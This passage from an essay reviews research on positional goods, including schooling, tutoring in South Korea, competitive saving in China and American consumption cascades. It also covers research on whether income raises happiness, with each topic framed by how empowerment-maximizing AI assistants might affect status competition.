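Average output is 50 in every row, so the additional degrees don't raise it. But the pay gap between graduates and non-graduates never shrinks, and it grows in percentage terms. Each new graduate is less productive than the existing graduates but more productive than the remaining non-graduates, so both groups' averages fall. Somebody deciding whether to attend would see a larger percentage premium than ever, mainly because average pay without a degree has fallen.

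Real economies grow for many reasons, which hides any such fall in pay. The premium alone therefore can't show which of the two explanations is right. The Norwegian comparison is more informative because it tests directly for a difference between pay and output.

### Tutoring in South Korea

The closest thing to a study of a population-wide race is *Status Externalities in Education and Low Birth Rates in Korea* (Kim, Tertilt and Yum, 2024). It argues that South Korean parents compete through their children's education, which makes each child expensive, so they have fewer children. About three quarters of Korean schoolchildren get private lessons, many in cram schools called hagwons, which can stay open until midnight. Parents spend an average of 9.2% of their income on each child's education, even though most children attend public schools. South Korea also has one of the lowest birth rates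 in the world.

They first checked whether families react to one another. Between 2009 and 2015, several regions made hagwons close at 10 or 11 p.m. instead of midnight. Only about 15% of students attended at 10 p.m. or later, and students from poorer families were much less likely to do so. The curfews reduced spending among the richest 15% of families, and poorer families then spent less too, although few of their children had been attending so late. When rich families cut their spending by 10%, families in the lower half of the income distribution cut theirs from about 6% of their household budget to about 5.5%, a drop of roughly 8%.

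This is unusually direct evidence of an arms race, because it shows one group slowing down when another does. It is also somewhat fragile, because when Kim and colleagues allow for nationwide changes from year to year, the estimates stay similar in size but become too imprecise to rule out no effect.

Kim and colleagues then built a model in which parents choose how many children to have and how much to spend on each. With n children, each of whom grows up to have skills h, parents get a benefit of:

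φ(n) × log(h − χh̃)

Here φ(n) increases with the number of children, h̃ is the average skill level among the top 15% of other people's children, and χ is the strength of the comparison. Kim and colleagues set χ to 0.078, which makes the model reproduce the effect they estimated from the curfews.

Such a small number can matter a lot to poorer families. Suppose the top children's skills average 10, so parents subtract 0.78. The comparison then makes a small improvement worth 11% more to the parents of a child with skills of 8, and 64% more to the parents of a child with skills of 2.

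Without any comparison, families in the model behave very differently:

| | With comparison | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Children per woman | 1.92 | 2.45 |
| Share of income spent per child, poorest fifth | 13.6% | 5.0% |
| Share of income spent per child, richest fifth | 10.2% | 6.3% |
| Childlessness in the poorest fifth | 5.2% | 0.2% |

Births are 28% higher without the comparison. That figure deserves some caution because it was 15% in Kim and colleagues' April 2022 draft. It also describes women born between 1970 and 1975, who had nearly two children each. The more recent fall to 0.78 children per woman in 2022 could have additional causes. Mahler, Tertilt and Yum (2025) have since applied the idea to more countries.

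The extra lessons in this model make children more skilled, so they are not pure waste. Kim and colleagues simulated a tax that reduces spending on each child from 11.0% of income to 7.4%. Average skills eventually fall by about 5%, and output per person by 10%, partly because people choose to work less. The parents who first pay the tax can be better off, but later generations are worse off on average. Kim and colleagues note that this would change if tutoring mainly taught children to pass entrance exams, because cutting it would then reduce their real skills very little.

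Scarce college places are enough to keep parents competing, as Hirsch's account would predict, even if nobody enjoys outranking the neighbors. The model's formula can be read as including that enjoyment, but in a second version parents care only about whether their own child gets into college, and the number of places is roughly fixed. Poor and rich families still respond to the tax by spending less, much as they did in the first version. Births hardly change, however, because the tax also makes it more expensive to get a child into college.

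### How much of the return is positional?

Here the positional share means the part of a person's gain from schooling that comes at other people's expense. For an ordinary year of school or college, the evidence seems compatible with a share between about 10% and 50%. The best single estimate, from Norway, is about 30%. The ends of the range are judgments, because no study measures the share for schooling as a whole.

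The positional share of a degree's value is unlikely to be zero, because the students studied by Lang and Kropp and by Bedard reacted to schooling that other people received. But it could be small. Employers seem to pay almost nothing for a high school diploma itself, and they learn about workers' ability in other ways, so signals should matter less as a career goes on. Any benefits of schooling to colleagues and neighbors would reduce the share further.

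It could be well above 30% for two reasons. The Norwegian reform affected teenagers who had to stay in school, but employers rely much more on university degrees to choose between applicants. The estimate also counts everything schooling teaches as a gain to society. But if a better-educated applicant gets one of a fixed number of good jobs, whoever would otherwise have had that job loses something, even if the winner's skills are real. Hirsch would have counted that loss as positional, and comparing different workers' wages can easily miss it.

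A share much above half is hard to reconcile with the IQ gains, or with the 10% to 15% returns from laws that employers could have known about. Germany is the main exception. Korean tutoring may be another, because in Kim and colleagues' model, comparison with other children accounts for well over half of what the poorest families spend.

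## Are savings, income and status positional too?

An empowerment-maximizing assistant might pursue more than schooling. Money, which is also part of Klyubin and colleagues' rule of thumb, is probably even more attractive because a person can exchange it for almost anything else. If money is about as positional as a degree, the arms race could spread to most of economic life.

### Choosing between two worlds

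Economists usually measure positional concern by asking people to choose between two imaginary worlds. In one, you earn $50,000 a year and everyone else earns $25,000. In the other, you earn $100,000 and everyone else earns $200,000. Prices are the same in both, so anyone who picks the first world gives up half their purchasing power to earn more than everyone else.

Solnick and Hemenway (1998), in *Is more always better?*, asked 257 faculty, students and staff at the Harvard School of Public Health questions like this. About half chose the lower income. The answers varied a lot from good to good. According to Overcoming Bias' *Mea Culpa*, physical attractiveness and intelligence were among the most positional goods, and vacation time was the least positional.

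The survey does not show that half the value of income is positional just because about half of people chose the poorer world. Suppose each doubling of income is worth the same to a person, who puts a weight of *w* on income relative to others and 1 − *w* on income itself. Moving from the poorer world to the richer one doubles the person's income, but they go from earning twice as much as others to earning half as much, which is a loss of two doublings in relative income. They therefore choose the poorer world if 2*w* is greater than 1 − *w*, which means *w* is above one third. So the survey suggests that about half of these people put at least a third of the weight on relative income.

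Later surveys mostly agree about which goods are more positional. *Are Positional Concerns Stronger in Some Domains than in Others?* (Solnick and Hemenway, 2005) found health and safety among the least positional. *How Much Do We Care About Absolute Versus Relative Income and Consumption* (Alpizar) surveyed students in Costa Rica, and *Do You Enjoy Having More Than Others?* (Carlsson, Johansson-Stenman and Martinsson, 2007) surveyed a random sample of Swedes. Both found cars more positional than time off. The University of Vermont reports that in later work by Solnick, Americans wanted to be "just ahead of the Joneses". Even that modest wish can keep a race going, because their neighbors may also want to be just ahead.

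These choices are hypothetical, and people may answer a different question from the one asked. Legal Planet's *The Environment as a Non-Positional Good* (2010) gives the example of people who prefer a $300,000 house where the median is $200,000 to a $400,000 house where the median is $600,000. Envy could explain this, but so could the best schools being in the neighborhoods with the most expensive houses. Oddly, people in the 2005 survey were also more positional about public goods, such as neighborhood playgrounds, than about private ones. Perhaps they wanted their neighborhood to beat others, or perhaps the method is noisy.

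Evidence from behavior is rarer. *The Power of Positional Concerns* (2008) found that professional athletes on below-average pay performed worse as their pay fell further below the average. But a team may pay less to a player it expects to decline, so this is weak support at best.

### What do people give up to keep up?

Robert Frank's main claim is that people spend too much on more positional goods and too little on less positional ones. A parent might take a longer or more dangerous job to afford a house near a better school. If other parents do the same, house prices rise and half the children still attend schools in the bottom half. The parents have given up free time and safety, which the surveys suggest are hardly positional, without improving their children's relative position. In *Are Positional Externalities Different?*, Frank argues that such competition causes bad feelings and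 also imposes large economic costs that people can't easily avoid.

A small invented example shows how the distortion arises. A household divides 100 units of resources between free time *f* and housing *h*, where h̄ is what the neighbors spend on housing, and its well-being is:

log *f* + ½ log *h* + ½ log(*h*/h̄)

Each household takes its neighbors' spending as given and puts 50 units into housing. But when everyone spends the same, the last term is zero, and the best amount for all of them is about 33. Spending 50 instead makes each household worse off by as much as a 5.5% cut in its resources would. If free time were positional to the same degree, the two effects would cancel and every household would choose about 33 on its own. Frank's argument therefore depends on some goods being more positional than others, which is what the surveys found.

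It is less clear how much people adjust their spending. In *Keeping Up with the Jansens* (2024), van Rooij, Coibion and colleagues ran a randomized experiment with a representative sample of Dutch households, telling some of them the average income or debt of people like them. This changed what the households believed about their peers, but had only a small effect on their spending in the following months. It is the cleanest test available, though a few months may be too short to show slower changes, such as moving to a bigger house.

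### Can everyone get richer and nobody be better off?

*Running to Keep in the Same Place* (Hopkins and Kornienko, 2004) models people who care about their rank in visible spending as well as about what they consume. In the model, almost everybody in a richer society spends more on display, and people at any given income are worse off than they would be in a poorer society.

The result is easy to check in an extreme case. Suppose visible spending has no use except to raise rank, and well-being is the money a person has left after that spending, multiplied by the share of people they outrank. In equilibrium, each person's visible spending equals the average income of everyone poorer than them. The table uses invented incomes, spread evenly over a range.

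| Range of incomes | Middle person's income | Spent on display | Left over | Well-being |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 to 40,000 | 30,000 | 25,000 | 5,000 | 2,500 |
| 40,000 to 60,000 | 50,000 | 45,000 | 5,000 | 2,500 |
| 25,000 to 35,000 | 30,000 | 27,500 | 2,500 | 1,250 |

When everyone gains 20,000, everyone spends the whole gain on display and keeps the same rank. Anyone who spent less would have more money left but lose too many places. In the last row, incomes are more equal and the middle person is worse off, because a little extra spending now moves a person past more people. Someone a quarter of the way up the income ranking is also worse off, even though their income rises from 25,000 to 27,500. Hopkins and Kornienko likewise find that the poor are worse off in a more equal society. Their *Status, Affluence, and Inequality* adds that raising the incomes of the poorest can hurt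 people in the middle even when their incomes rise too.

These conclusions depend on people caring only about rank. Hopkins (2021), in *Cardinal Sins?*, considers people who care about how far ahead others are. Under some versions of that concern, higher incomes at the top make the middle classes spend more and leave them worse off, even when their own incomes stay the same. This can't happen in the rank model, because each person's spending depends only on people poorer than them. In one experiment Hopkins cites, a mixture of rank and distance fit people's judgments best.

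An assistant that maximizes its user's future options would not buy a watch to impress the neighbors unless the watch gave the user new options. The user's rank would matter where it decides who gets something, such as a place at a good school. The assistant would therefore probably compete less through display than its user would, and more through wealth.

### Saving to win a spouse

Chinese households saved 16% of their disposable income in 1990 and 30% in 2007. Wei and Zhang (2011), in *The Competitive Saving Motive*, attribute much of the increase to competition for wives. In 2005, men aged 25 or under outnumbered women of the same age by about 30 million, mainly because of sex-selective abortion. Parents of a son compete by saving for a house and a wedding. In 26 villages in Guizhou province, the median wedding cost the groom's family more than eight times the average annual income per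 person.

Wei and Zhang asked whether families with a son save more where women are scarcer. Comparing them with families with daughters wouldn't test the idea, because parents of daughters may need to save more for their own old age. In a 2002 survey covering 122 rural counties and 70 cities, rural families with one son did save more where women were scarcer. An increase in the ratio of young men to young women from 1.05 to 1.14, about what happened nationally between 1990 and 2007, was associated with a savings rate roughly 12 percentage points higher for these families. Among rural families with one daughter, savings showed no clear relationship to the ratio. These families may have saved less because they could expect a richer son-in-law, but they may also have saved more out of worry about their daughter's bargaining power in the marriage.

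Wei and Zhang estimate in their abstract that this explains about half of the national increase, but their individual estimates range widely. A comparison of provinces over time implies that the changing sex ratio added about 2.5 points to the savings rate, or 16% of the rise. They think this is too low because they inferred past sex ratios from a later census, and errors in those ratios make the relationship look weaker than it is. So they used differences in provincial fines for unauthorized births, set 14 years earlier, to isolate changes in the sex ratio that saving could not have caused. This raises the estimate to 9.7 points, or 60% of the rise. Adding the share of people exempt from birth quotas as another source of variation lowers it to about a third.

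The competition looks real, because it is hard to explain otherwise why having a son matters more where women are scarce. Its size is much less certain. If provinces with heavy fines also changed in other ways that encouraged saving, the 60% estimate is too high.

A shortage of women can raise or lower household saving, depending on which side pays for the marriage. Horioka and Terada-Hagiwara, in *Premarital sex ratios and household saving rates*, examined South Korea and India from 1975 to 2010. In South Korea, where the groom's side pays for the home, a shortage of women was associated with more saving, as in China. In India, where the bride's side pays large dowries, it was associated with less. This fits the idea that brides' families can pay smaller dowries when women are scarce, but the evidence is a single series of annual figures for each country.

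### Spending to keep up with the rich

In the United States, comparison with richer neighbors seems to reduce saving. Bertrand and Morse (2013), in *Trickle-Down Consumption*, combined household spending from 1980 to 2008 with data on incomes in each state. When income at the 90th percentile in a state rose by 10%, middle-income households there spent 2.2% more, although their own incomes had not changed. If top incomes had grown only as fast as the median, middle-income households would have spent 2.6% to 3.2% ($1,271 to $1,571) less per year by 2005.

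Robert Frank calls this pattern an "expenditure cascade". He explained in *Trickle-down consumption* (Bangor Daily News, 2013) that what people think they need depends on the people around them.

Bertrand and Morse tested several other explanations. Rising top incomes in a state did not predict faster income growth for middle-income households, and those households did not expect it. Renters spent more too, so rising home values can't fully explain the increase, and neither can higher local prices. It may still be that rich customers attract better shops and restaurants, where everyone else then spends more. In the 2013 version, the evidence for that was somewhat stronger than the evidence for status. But the published version emphasizes that middle-income households moved more of their budgets to visible goods, which suggests that status plays a role.

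The effect on total saving was modest. The American personal savings rate fell from about 10% in the early 1980s to about 1.5% in 2005. By their rough calculation, the 2005 rate would have been 2.6% to 2.8% without this effect, so the effect explains around a seventh of the fall.

The Chinese and American results are compatible if families compete on whatever determines who gets the prize. Wei and Zhang suggest that displaying wealth may get a man more dates, but that marriage depends more on actual wealth. An empowerment-maximizing assistant would probably push its user toward saving, since money in the bank leaves more options open than a kitchen renovation does. Such assistants might therefore weaken competition through spending, as in the American results, and strengthen competition through saving, as in the Chinese ones.

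### Why extra saving is not simply lost

Wei and Zhang call the extra saving futile in aggregate, because the number of men without wives doesn't depend on how much anyone saves. A related paper, Du and Wei's *A Theory of the Competitive Saving Motive*, describes an arms race in household savings. If all the men could agree to save proportionally less, the same ones would marry. But Wei and Zhang acknowledge that the theory doesn't prove the saving is wasteful for society as a whole, since wives share their husbands' savings.

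A family that saves to compete with others and loses still has the money, unlike the loser of a Tullock contest. With six months' expenses in the bank, it can survive a lost job no matter how much the neighbors have. Savings can also finance machines and buildings that raise other people's wages. If capital earns a third of national income, a 10% larger capital stock raises output by about 3%. *The Competitive Saving Motive* (Wei and Zhang, 2016) reports that families with sons in places with few women were also more likely to start businesses, some of which presumably benefited their customers.

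Saving is most like a contest when people use it to buy things in fixed supply. Suppose twenty families want ten plots by the sea. If all twenty double their savings, the price of a plot roughly doubles and ten families still go without. The extra money buyers spend goes to the earlier owners of the land. Something like this seems to have happened in Chinese cities. Wei and Zhang (2011) estimated that a 0.1 increase in the sex ratio went with homes that cost about 7.4% more. Half of that was for extra space and half was a higher price for the same space.

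If the number of futures open to a person is proportional to what they can buy, as in the earlier contest over money, doubling one person's savings adds one bit of empowerment. If everyone's savings double, and people spend half their money on things in fixed supply whose prices also double, each person can buy about 41% more, which adds only half a bit. In general, the share of the gain that is lost equals the share of spending on things in fixed supply.

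### Does falling behind remove real abilities?

In *Poor, Relatively Speaking* (1983), the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen argued that having less income than others can leave a person unable, in absolute terms, to do certain things, which is a reason to care about relative income even without envy. He cited Adam Smith's observation that the Greeks and Romans lived comfortably without linen, but a day laborer in eighteenth-century Europe would be ashamed to appear in public without a linen shirt. Appearing in public without shame is the same ability in both societies, but it costs more in the richer one. Frank (2005) gives the harsher example of early famines, in which there was always some food, and those with relatively large holdings ate while others starved.

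Sen's point helps the defender of empowerment, because an assistant that moves a poor user up the income scale may give that person real abilities they lacked. It also helps the critic, because the income needed for those abilities rises when other people's incomes rise. Suppose taking part in ordinary social life requires 60% of the median income. If the median is 100, a person with 50 can't take part. If an assistant raises only this person's income by 20%, they have the 60 they need. If assistants raise everybody's income by 20%, the requirement becomes 72, and the person still can't take part with 60.

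But everyone could have social participation at once, unlike a seaside plot. If help goes only to people below the threshold, they can all reach it without moving the median. This is almost the reverse of the rank model, where bringing incomes closer together made the poor worse off. The two models differ on whether people need to be above others or only not too far below them, and both needs probably exist. People may need to be above others to get a job, but to afford a phone or a decent coat, they mostly just need not to be too far below.

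### Some status contests are worse than others

Some contests for rank do more harm than others. The economist Roger Congleton, whose work the writer Rob Henderson summarizes, distinguishes them by their effect on outsiders. Climbers competing to reach the highest peaks do little for anyone else, while scientists competing for prestige produce knowledge that benefits other people. Duels and street races hurt bystanders, and societies have tended to suppress them.

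Congleton also separates contests within small groups, such as an academic field or a sport, from society-wide contests, such as those over wealth and education. People can leave a chess club more easily than they can stop caring about money, so wasteful society-wide contests tend to last longer.

Vlad Tarko's *Polycentric status contests* is more optimistic. In the abstract on Marginal Revolution, he argues that markets split up the worst hierarchies, and that they also tend to eliminate some positional goods and turn the most damaging contests into more useful competition for prestige. Governments, he says, often prop up a single dominant hierarchy. The Cato Institute's *Conspicuous Frugality* similarly objects that Frank and others treat income as the only thing people compete over, when each new hobby, church or musical genre gives them another way to stand out.

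That is plausible for people who want esteem. It is less reassuring for assistants that count the futures open to their users, because being rich gives a person many more options than being the best birdwatcher in town. Such an assistant would tend to steer its user out of the small, mostly harmless contests and into the society-wide ones, which are the hardest to leave. Whether outsiders benefit would then depend on how people make their money. Inventing a cheaper battery leaves others better off, while buying land before the neighbors do mostly does not.

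The following ranking is partly a judgment, because surveys, price data and savings rates don't measure the same thing.

| Good | How positional | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Top jobs, titles and other ranks | Almost entirely | Only one person can hold each place, though outsiders may gain from the contest |
| Homes in good locations | Highly | Land is fixed, and prices rise when buyers have more |
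| Cars, clothes and other visible goods | Fairly highly | People choose them positionally in surveys and spend more on them near the rich |
| Income | Partly | Many people would trade some of it for a lead, but it also buys things that aren't scarce |
| Schooling | Partly, perhaps 10% to 50% | It ranks people and also teaches them |
| Savings | Less, except when meant for housing or marriage | They protect against shocks and finance investment |
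| Free time | Slightly | It is among the least positional goods in surveys |
| Health and safety | Slightly | A neighbor's good health rarely makes one's own worth less |

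## Are people happier when everyone has more?

If assistants made everyone richer but nobody happier, there could be two different reasons. People may get used to what they have, which psychologists call hedonic adaptation. They may also judge what they have by what others have, which is called social comparison, so gains that everyone makes would partly cancel out. People often use the word "treadmill" for both.

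A gain is positional only if people compare themselves with others, not because they get used to it. A hermit who moves to a warmer cave will probably get used to the warmth, but his move leaves nobody else worse off. But if Ana's raise makes Ben less content with his own pay, his loss offsets part of her gain.

Both effects can occur together. In an invented example, Ana's satisfaction rises by 3 points when her income doubles, but falls by 1 point when her neighbors' incomes double and by another point once she is used to her own higher income.

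| | At first | Years later |
|---|---|---|
| Only Ana's income doubles | +3 | +2 |
| Everyone's income doubles | +2 | +1 |

Ana loses a point to adaptation in both rows, so getting richer is less worthwhile whatever her neighbors do. Comparison takes away a third of her gain at first, and half of the smaller gain that remains years later. The share grows because Ana gets used to her own wealth but never to her neighbors'. If she got used to theirs too, the loss from comparison would also fade.

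### Do people get used to being richer?

Philip Brickman and Donald Campbell described the hedonic treadmill in a 1971 essay, *Hedonic Relativism and Planning the Good Society*. People stop noticing a constant noise or smell, which leaves their attention free for whatever is new. If happiness works the same way, it responds more to changes in a person's circumstances than to the circumstances themselves.

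The famous test came seven years later, when *Lottery winners and accident victims* (Brickman, Coates and Janoff-Bulman, 1978) compared 22 major lottery winners with 22 non-winners and 29 people paralyzed in accidents. The winners were not significantly happier than the non-winners, and they took less pleasure in everyday events. The New Republic's *Winning the Lottery or A Car Accident* cites the study when it answers a flat "no" to whether a lottery can buy happiness.

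The study is too weak to settle whether winning made people happier. On a scale from 0 to 5, the winners rated their happiness at 4.0 and the comparison group at 3.8. With 22 people in each group, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least almost 0.9 standard deviations, which is very large for this kind of research. Nobody had measured the winners' happiness before they won. The paralyzed people averaged about 3.0, clearly lower than the other groups, although popular accounts often present them as proof that people can adapt to anything.

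Panel studies, which interview the same people year after year, give better evidence. The psychologist Richard Lucas and co-authors followed people in Germany through major events. On average, people who married were happier at first but then returned to about where they had started. People who lost their jobs did not recover completely, even after finding new ones. In a 2007 study of disability, Lucas found that happiness fell by 0.4 to 1.3 standard deviations, with little recovery. Andrew Oswald and Nattavudh Powdthavee (2008) estimated that people recover 30% to 50% of the initial loss, more than Lucas found but well short of full adaptation. Replication Index (2026) also objects that adaptation theory can't explain couples who stay happy together for 50 years.

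People seem to get used to higher income, at least partly. Rafael Di Tella and co-authors (2010) studied 7,812 people in Germany between 1984 and 2000. They found that people adapted to a higher income over the following four years, but found no clear sign that people adapted to a higher-status job. In the first year, one standard deviation of extra status went with as much happiness as about half a standard deviation of extra income. Averaged over five years, it went with as much happiness as nearly three standard deviations of extra income. If this is right, the most positional rewards are also the ones whose effect on happiness lasts, as in the example where Ana gets used to her own income but not to her neighbors'.

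People who earn more differ from others in many ways, so lottery studies are a cleaner test of whether money makes people happier, provided they include enough people. Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2020) surveyed more than 3,000 Swedish lottery players 5 to 22 years after a draw and compared winners of large prizes with similar players who had won less or nothing. The winners were more satisfied with their lives, by about 0.04 standard deviations for each $100,000, and the difference showed no sign of shrinking over time. At that rate, a $1 million prize would add about 0.4 standard deviations. A study comparing 22 people with 22 others would usually fail to detect a difference of that size.

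According to *A large lottery win makes us more content with life*, a summary from the Swedish Institute for Social Research (SOFI), the Swedish researchers asked people separately how happy they were and how satisfied they were with their lives. Winning had a significantly smaller effect on happiness and mental health than on life satisfaction. Much of the increase in life satisfaction seems to come from people being more satisfied with their finances. So money has a lasting effect on how people judge their lives, but perhaps little effect on how they feel from day to day.

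That result is hard to reconcile with full adaptation, but it doesn't show that everyone would be more satisfied if everyone won. A lottery winner becomes richer and also moves ahead of other people, and part of the lasting satisfaction could come from being ahead.

### Do other people's gains hurt?

Erzo Luttmer tested this in *Neighbors as Negatives* (2005). He matched survey responses from Americans interviewed in the late 1980s and again in the early 1990s with average earnings in their local areas, each with very roughly 150,000 people. Among people with the same income, those in areas with higher earnings were less happy. An increase in neighbors' earnings reduced happiness about as much as an equal fall in a person's own income. Taken literally, this would mean that general income growth adds nothing to happiness, since the two effects would cancel.

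The size of the area seems to matter, though. *Local Neighbors as Positives, Regional Neighbors as Negatives* (2016) found that Americans' well-being tended to be higher in richer ZIP codes but lower in richer metropolitan areas. Other people's income can affect a person through better public services, higher living costs and expectations about the person's own future income, as well as through envy or sympathy. For example, a rich street may have good schools and quiet nights, while a rich city mostly has expensive housing. Studies of neighbors mix these effects together, including some that have nothing to do with comparison.

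An experiment at the University of California isolates the effect of comparison much better, because it changed what people knew about others' pay without changing anyone's pay. In 2008 the *Sacramento Bee* newspaper put the salaries of all state employees on a searchable website. For *Inequality at Work* (2011), Card, Mas and colleagues e-mailed a random selection of employees at three campuses about the site, then surveyed all employees there a few days later. The e-mail raised the share who had used the site from about 20% to almost 50%. Most of the new users looked up colleagues in their own department.

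The model behind the experiment has two parts:

satisfaction = u(w) + v(w − m)

Here *w* is a person's own pay, *m* is what they believe their colleagues earn, *u* is the value of the pay itself and *v* is the feeling that comes from comparing their pay with their colleagues'. The e-mail could change only *m*. If everyone received the same raise, *u* would rise and *v* would stay the same.

People paid less than the median for their department and type of job became less satisfied by about a tenth of a standard deviation. The share of them who were very likely to look for a new job rose by 4.3 percentage points, or about a fifth. People paid more than the median were no more satisfied than before. Most of the effect came from the lowest-paid quarter, and a person's rank in the department mattered more than the gap in dollars.

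The effect of a tenth of a standard deviation is an average over everyone who got the e-mail, including the majority who ignored it or already knew about the site. If the whole effect came from the 28% whom the e-mail prompted to look, it was about 0.36 standard deviations for them. Card and colleagues treat that as an upper limit, because people who care most about relative pay were probably the most likely to look.

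The low-paid employees evidently did not take their colleagues' higher pay as good news, although it could reasonably have suggested that they had a raise coming. Only about one in five employees answered the survey, but the content of the main e-mail probably did not discourage people from responding, because a placebo e-mail about top administrators' pay lowered the response rate by a similar amount.

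The lopsided result is worse than a zero-sum one, because the people at the bottom lost satisfaction while nobody at the top gained any from seeing how far ahead they were.

Norway's tax records were already public, but in 2001 they became easy to search online. In *The Effects of Income Transparency on Well-Being*, Perez-Truglia (2020) studied the effects of this change using surveys from 1985 to 2013, in part by comparing people with better and worse internet access. He found that transparency increased the gap in happiness between richer and poorer people by 29%, and the gap in life satisfaction by 21%.

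These figures give a rough minimum for how much of the gap is due to comparison. If the happiness gap was 100 before the change and 129 after it, the additional 29 make up 22% of the later gap. For life satisfaction, the share is 17%. Norwegians surely compared themselves with each other before 2001, so the full share should be higher. The estimate assumes that the websites affected well-being only by making relative income more visible. It includes any benefit people got when neighbors looked up their income and treated them with more respect, but that benefit is positional too.

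Contrary evidence comes from a Dutch lottery that gives prizes to ticket holders in a randomly chosen postal code. Peter Kuhn and co-authors, whom Card and colleagues cite, found that people were no less happy when their neighbors won, but that those living next door to winners spent more on cars. Perhaps a neighbor's luck is easier to accept than a colleague's higher salary because winning a lottery isn't a sign of merit. The car purchases suggest that people may try to keep up even when they don't report feeling worse.

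### How much happier are richer people?

Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton reported in 2010 that Americans' day-to-day happiness rose with household income up to about $75,000 and then stopped rising. For years, that was the best-known number in this field. If they were right, assistants that helped well-off users earn more would not make them happier from day to day.

In *Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000 per year*, Killingsworth (2021) prompted people on their phones at various times of day and asked how they felt right then. Each doubling of income was associated with about the same increase in happiness, both above and below $80,000.

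The two sides then worked together, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as a go-between. Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers (2023), in *Income and emotional well-being*, reanalyzed the phone data from 33,391 employed adults. They concluded that happiness levels off at about $100,000 only for the least happy 15% to 20% of people, and that it rises faster above that point for the happiest 30%. Kahneman and Deaton had missed this because their survey asked yes-or-no questions about the previous day. Most high earners already gave the happiest possible answers, so the survey could not detect differences in how happy they were.

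Even the leveling off among unhappy people is in doubt. Arslan (2024), in *The miseries that remain may yet be alleviated*, points out that the joint analysis assumed a threshold at $100,000 and allowed for a jump in happiness there. When he estimated the curve without assuming a threshold, a straight line fit about as well. Any flattening may occur only above $200,000, where there are few data.

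Killingsworth found that millionaires and billionaires were significantly happier than people earning more than $500,000 a year, according to BNN Bloomberg's *You can never have too much money, happiness researcher finds* (2024). In *The Happiness of Millionaires*, Donnelly, Zheng and colleagues found that greater wealth among millionaires was associated with modestly greater happiness, but only above $8 million to $10 million. They also found that millionaires who had earned their money were moderately happier than those who had inherited it.

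Some analyses of American and German surveys, listed in *Money Does Not Always Buy Happiness, but Are Richer People Less Happy*, found no link between income and happiness during the day. On balance a hard ceiling still looks unlikely, but the argument over it has drawn attention away from how small the relationship is. In the phone data, the median person with a household income of $250,000 was about 5 points happier, on a scale of 100, than the median person with $15,000. That is about four doublings of income, or little more than 1 point per doubling. In the earlier examples where money determines how many futures a person can choose from, each doubling also adds one bit of empowerment, so one bit gained this way would go with about 1 point of happiness.

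Even that point may not be entirely due to money. Being happier may help people earn more, and richer people are by definition ahead of others. Killingsworth and colleagues stress that they compare different people at one time, so their results can't predict what would happen if everyone's income rose together.

### Do countries get happier as they grow?

In 1974, the economist Richard Easterlin described what is now called the Easterlin paradox. Richer Americans were happier than poorer ones, but Americans as a whole had become no happier between 1946 and 1970, even though their incomes had risen a great deal.

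Adaptation alone can't explain the paradox. If people got completely used to their incomes, those who had been rich for decades would be no happier than those who had been poor for decades. Easterlin's main explanation is comparison. In Ana's example, people with twice the income are 2 points happier in the long run, while doubling everyone's income adds only 1 point. The 1-point difference is the effect of comparison. The dispute over the paradox matters so much here because if growth raises a country's happiness as much as a higher income raises one person's, comparison causes no net loss of happiness.

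Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers argued in 2008 that people are generally happier when everyone has more. With many more countries and better surveys than Easterlin had in 1974, they found that each doubling of income goes with about a quarter of a standard deviation more well-being. The figure was about the same whether they compared people within a country or rich countries with poor ones. The estimate for changes over time was similar but much less certain. In Japan, often cited as an example of growth without greater happiness, the survey questions had changed over the years. During periods when the questions stayed the same, satisfaction generally rose with the economy. Stevenson and Wolfers accepted that the United States had grown richer without becoming happier.

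Easterlin replied that they had confused short-run movements with long-run trends. People are less happy in a recession and recover in the boom that follows, so a survey series that starts in a recession will show income and happiness rising together. Over longer periods, he and his co-authors found no significant relationship between a country's growth and its change in happiness. In China, their most striking case, consumption per person grew at least fourfold between 1990 and 2010, while life satisfaction fell and then recovered, ending no higher than it began. Easterlin and Kelsey O'Connor repeated the argument in *The Easterlin Paradox*, a handbook chapter from the early 2020s.

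China in those years also lost much of its guaranteed employment and its social safety net, which could well have hidden a benefit from growth. In most countries, the expected benefit is small. Twelve years of 2% annual growth make an economy about 27% richer, which by Stevenson and Wolfers's estimate should raise well-being by only 0.08 standard deviations. A change in the order of survey questions or an unpopular government could easily cancel that gain. If well-being stays flat for a decade or two, that is therefore weak evidence that growth doesn't raise it. But the estimates are too imprecise to show that growth raises a country's well-being as much as a higher income raises a person's.

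Regional comparisons within China suggest that the answer may depend on which feelings researchers measure. In *Income and Well-Being*, people with higher incomes were happier, more satisfied and had fewer negative emotions. People in richer counties also had fewer negative emotions, but they were neither happier nor more satisfied. One explanation is that hunger and cold hurt regardless of what the neighbors have. If so, comparing themselves with others reduces the pleasure people get from wealth more than the relief they get from escaping poverty.

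### Has the scale moved?

All these national trends depend on a 7 out of 10 meaning the same thing in different decades. For example, a woman in 1950 whose life is worth 60 on some true scale, and who can imagine nothing better than 100, might rate her life 6 out of 10. If her granddaughter's life is worth 90 but she can imagine a life worth 150, she would also answer 6. The surveys would show no progress, even though the granddaughter's life is 50% better.

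Alberto Prati and Claudia Senik make this objection in *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?* (2025). They found old American surveys in which people rated both their present and their past lives, and used the ratings of the past to correct for changes in how people used the scale. Americans' corrected well-being ratings rose substantially between the 1950s and the early 2000s, roughly in step with the economy. If they are right, the Easterlin paradox is largely an artifact of how people answer the question.

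However, the correction relies on memory, which Prati and Senik themselves have shown to be biased here. In *Feeling Good Is Feeling Better* (2022), they compared how satisfied Europeans remembered being with what the same people had reported at the time. On average, people remembered being less satisfied than they had reported, and so overstated how much their lives had improved. A correction based on such memories could therefore show an increase in satisfaction that didn't happen.

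A shifting scale could also be mistaken for an effect of comparison. When Ben learns that his colleagues earn more, he may raise his idea of a perfect salary and give his own a lower score without feeling any worse. But the low-paid employees in California also became more likely to plan a job search, and there were some signs that more of them left. A change in how they used the scale would not make people leave. The objection is therefore weaker against the evidence for comparison than against the evidence that whole countries have stopped getting happier.

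### Can people have more options and feel no better?

Happiness surveys don't measure what people can do, so a flat national trend in happiness can't show that people's options haven't grown. Options and satisfaction can even move in opposite directions. The e-mail in California plausibly widened employees' options by giving them information they could use to ask for a raise or find a better job, but it made the lowest-paid less content. An assistant that maximized its user's empowerment would presumably look up the salaries even if doing so made the user less content.

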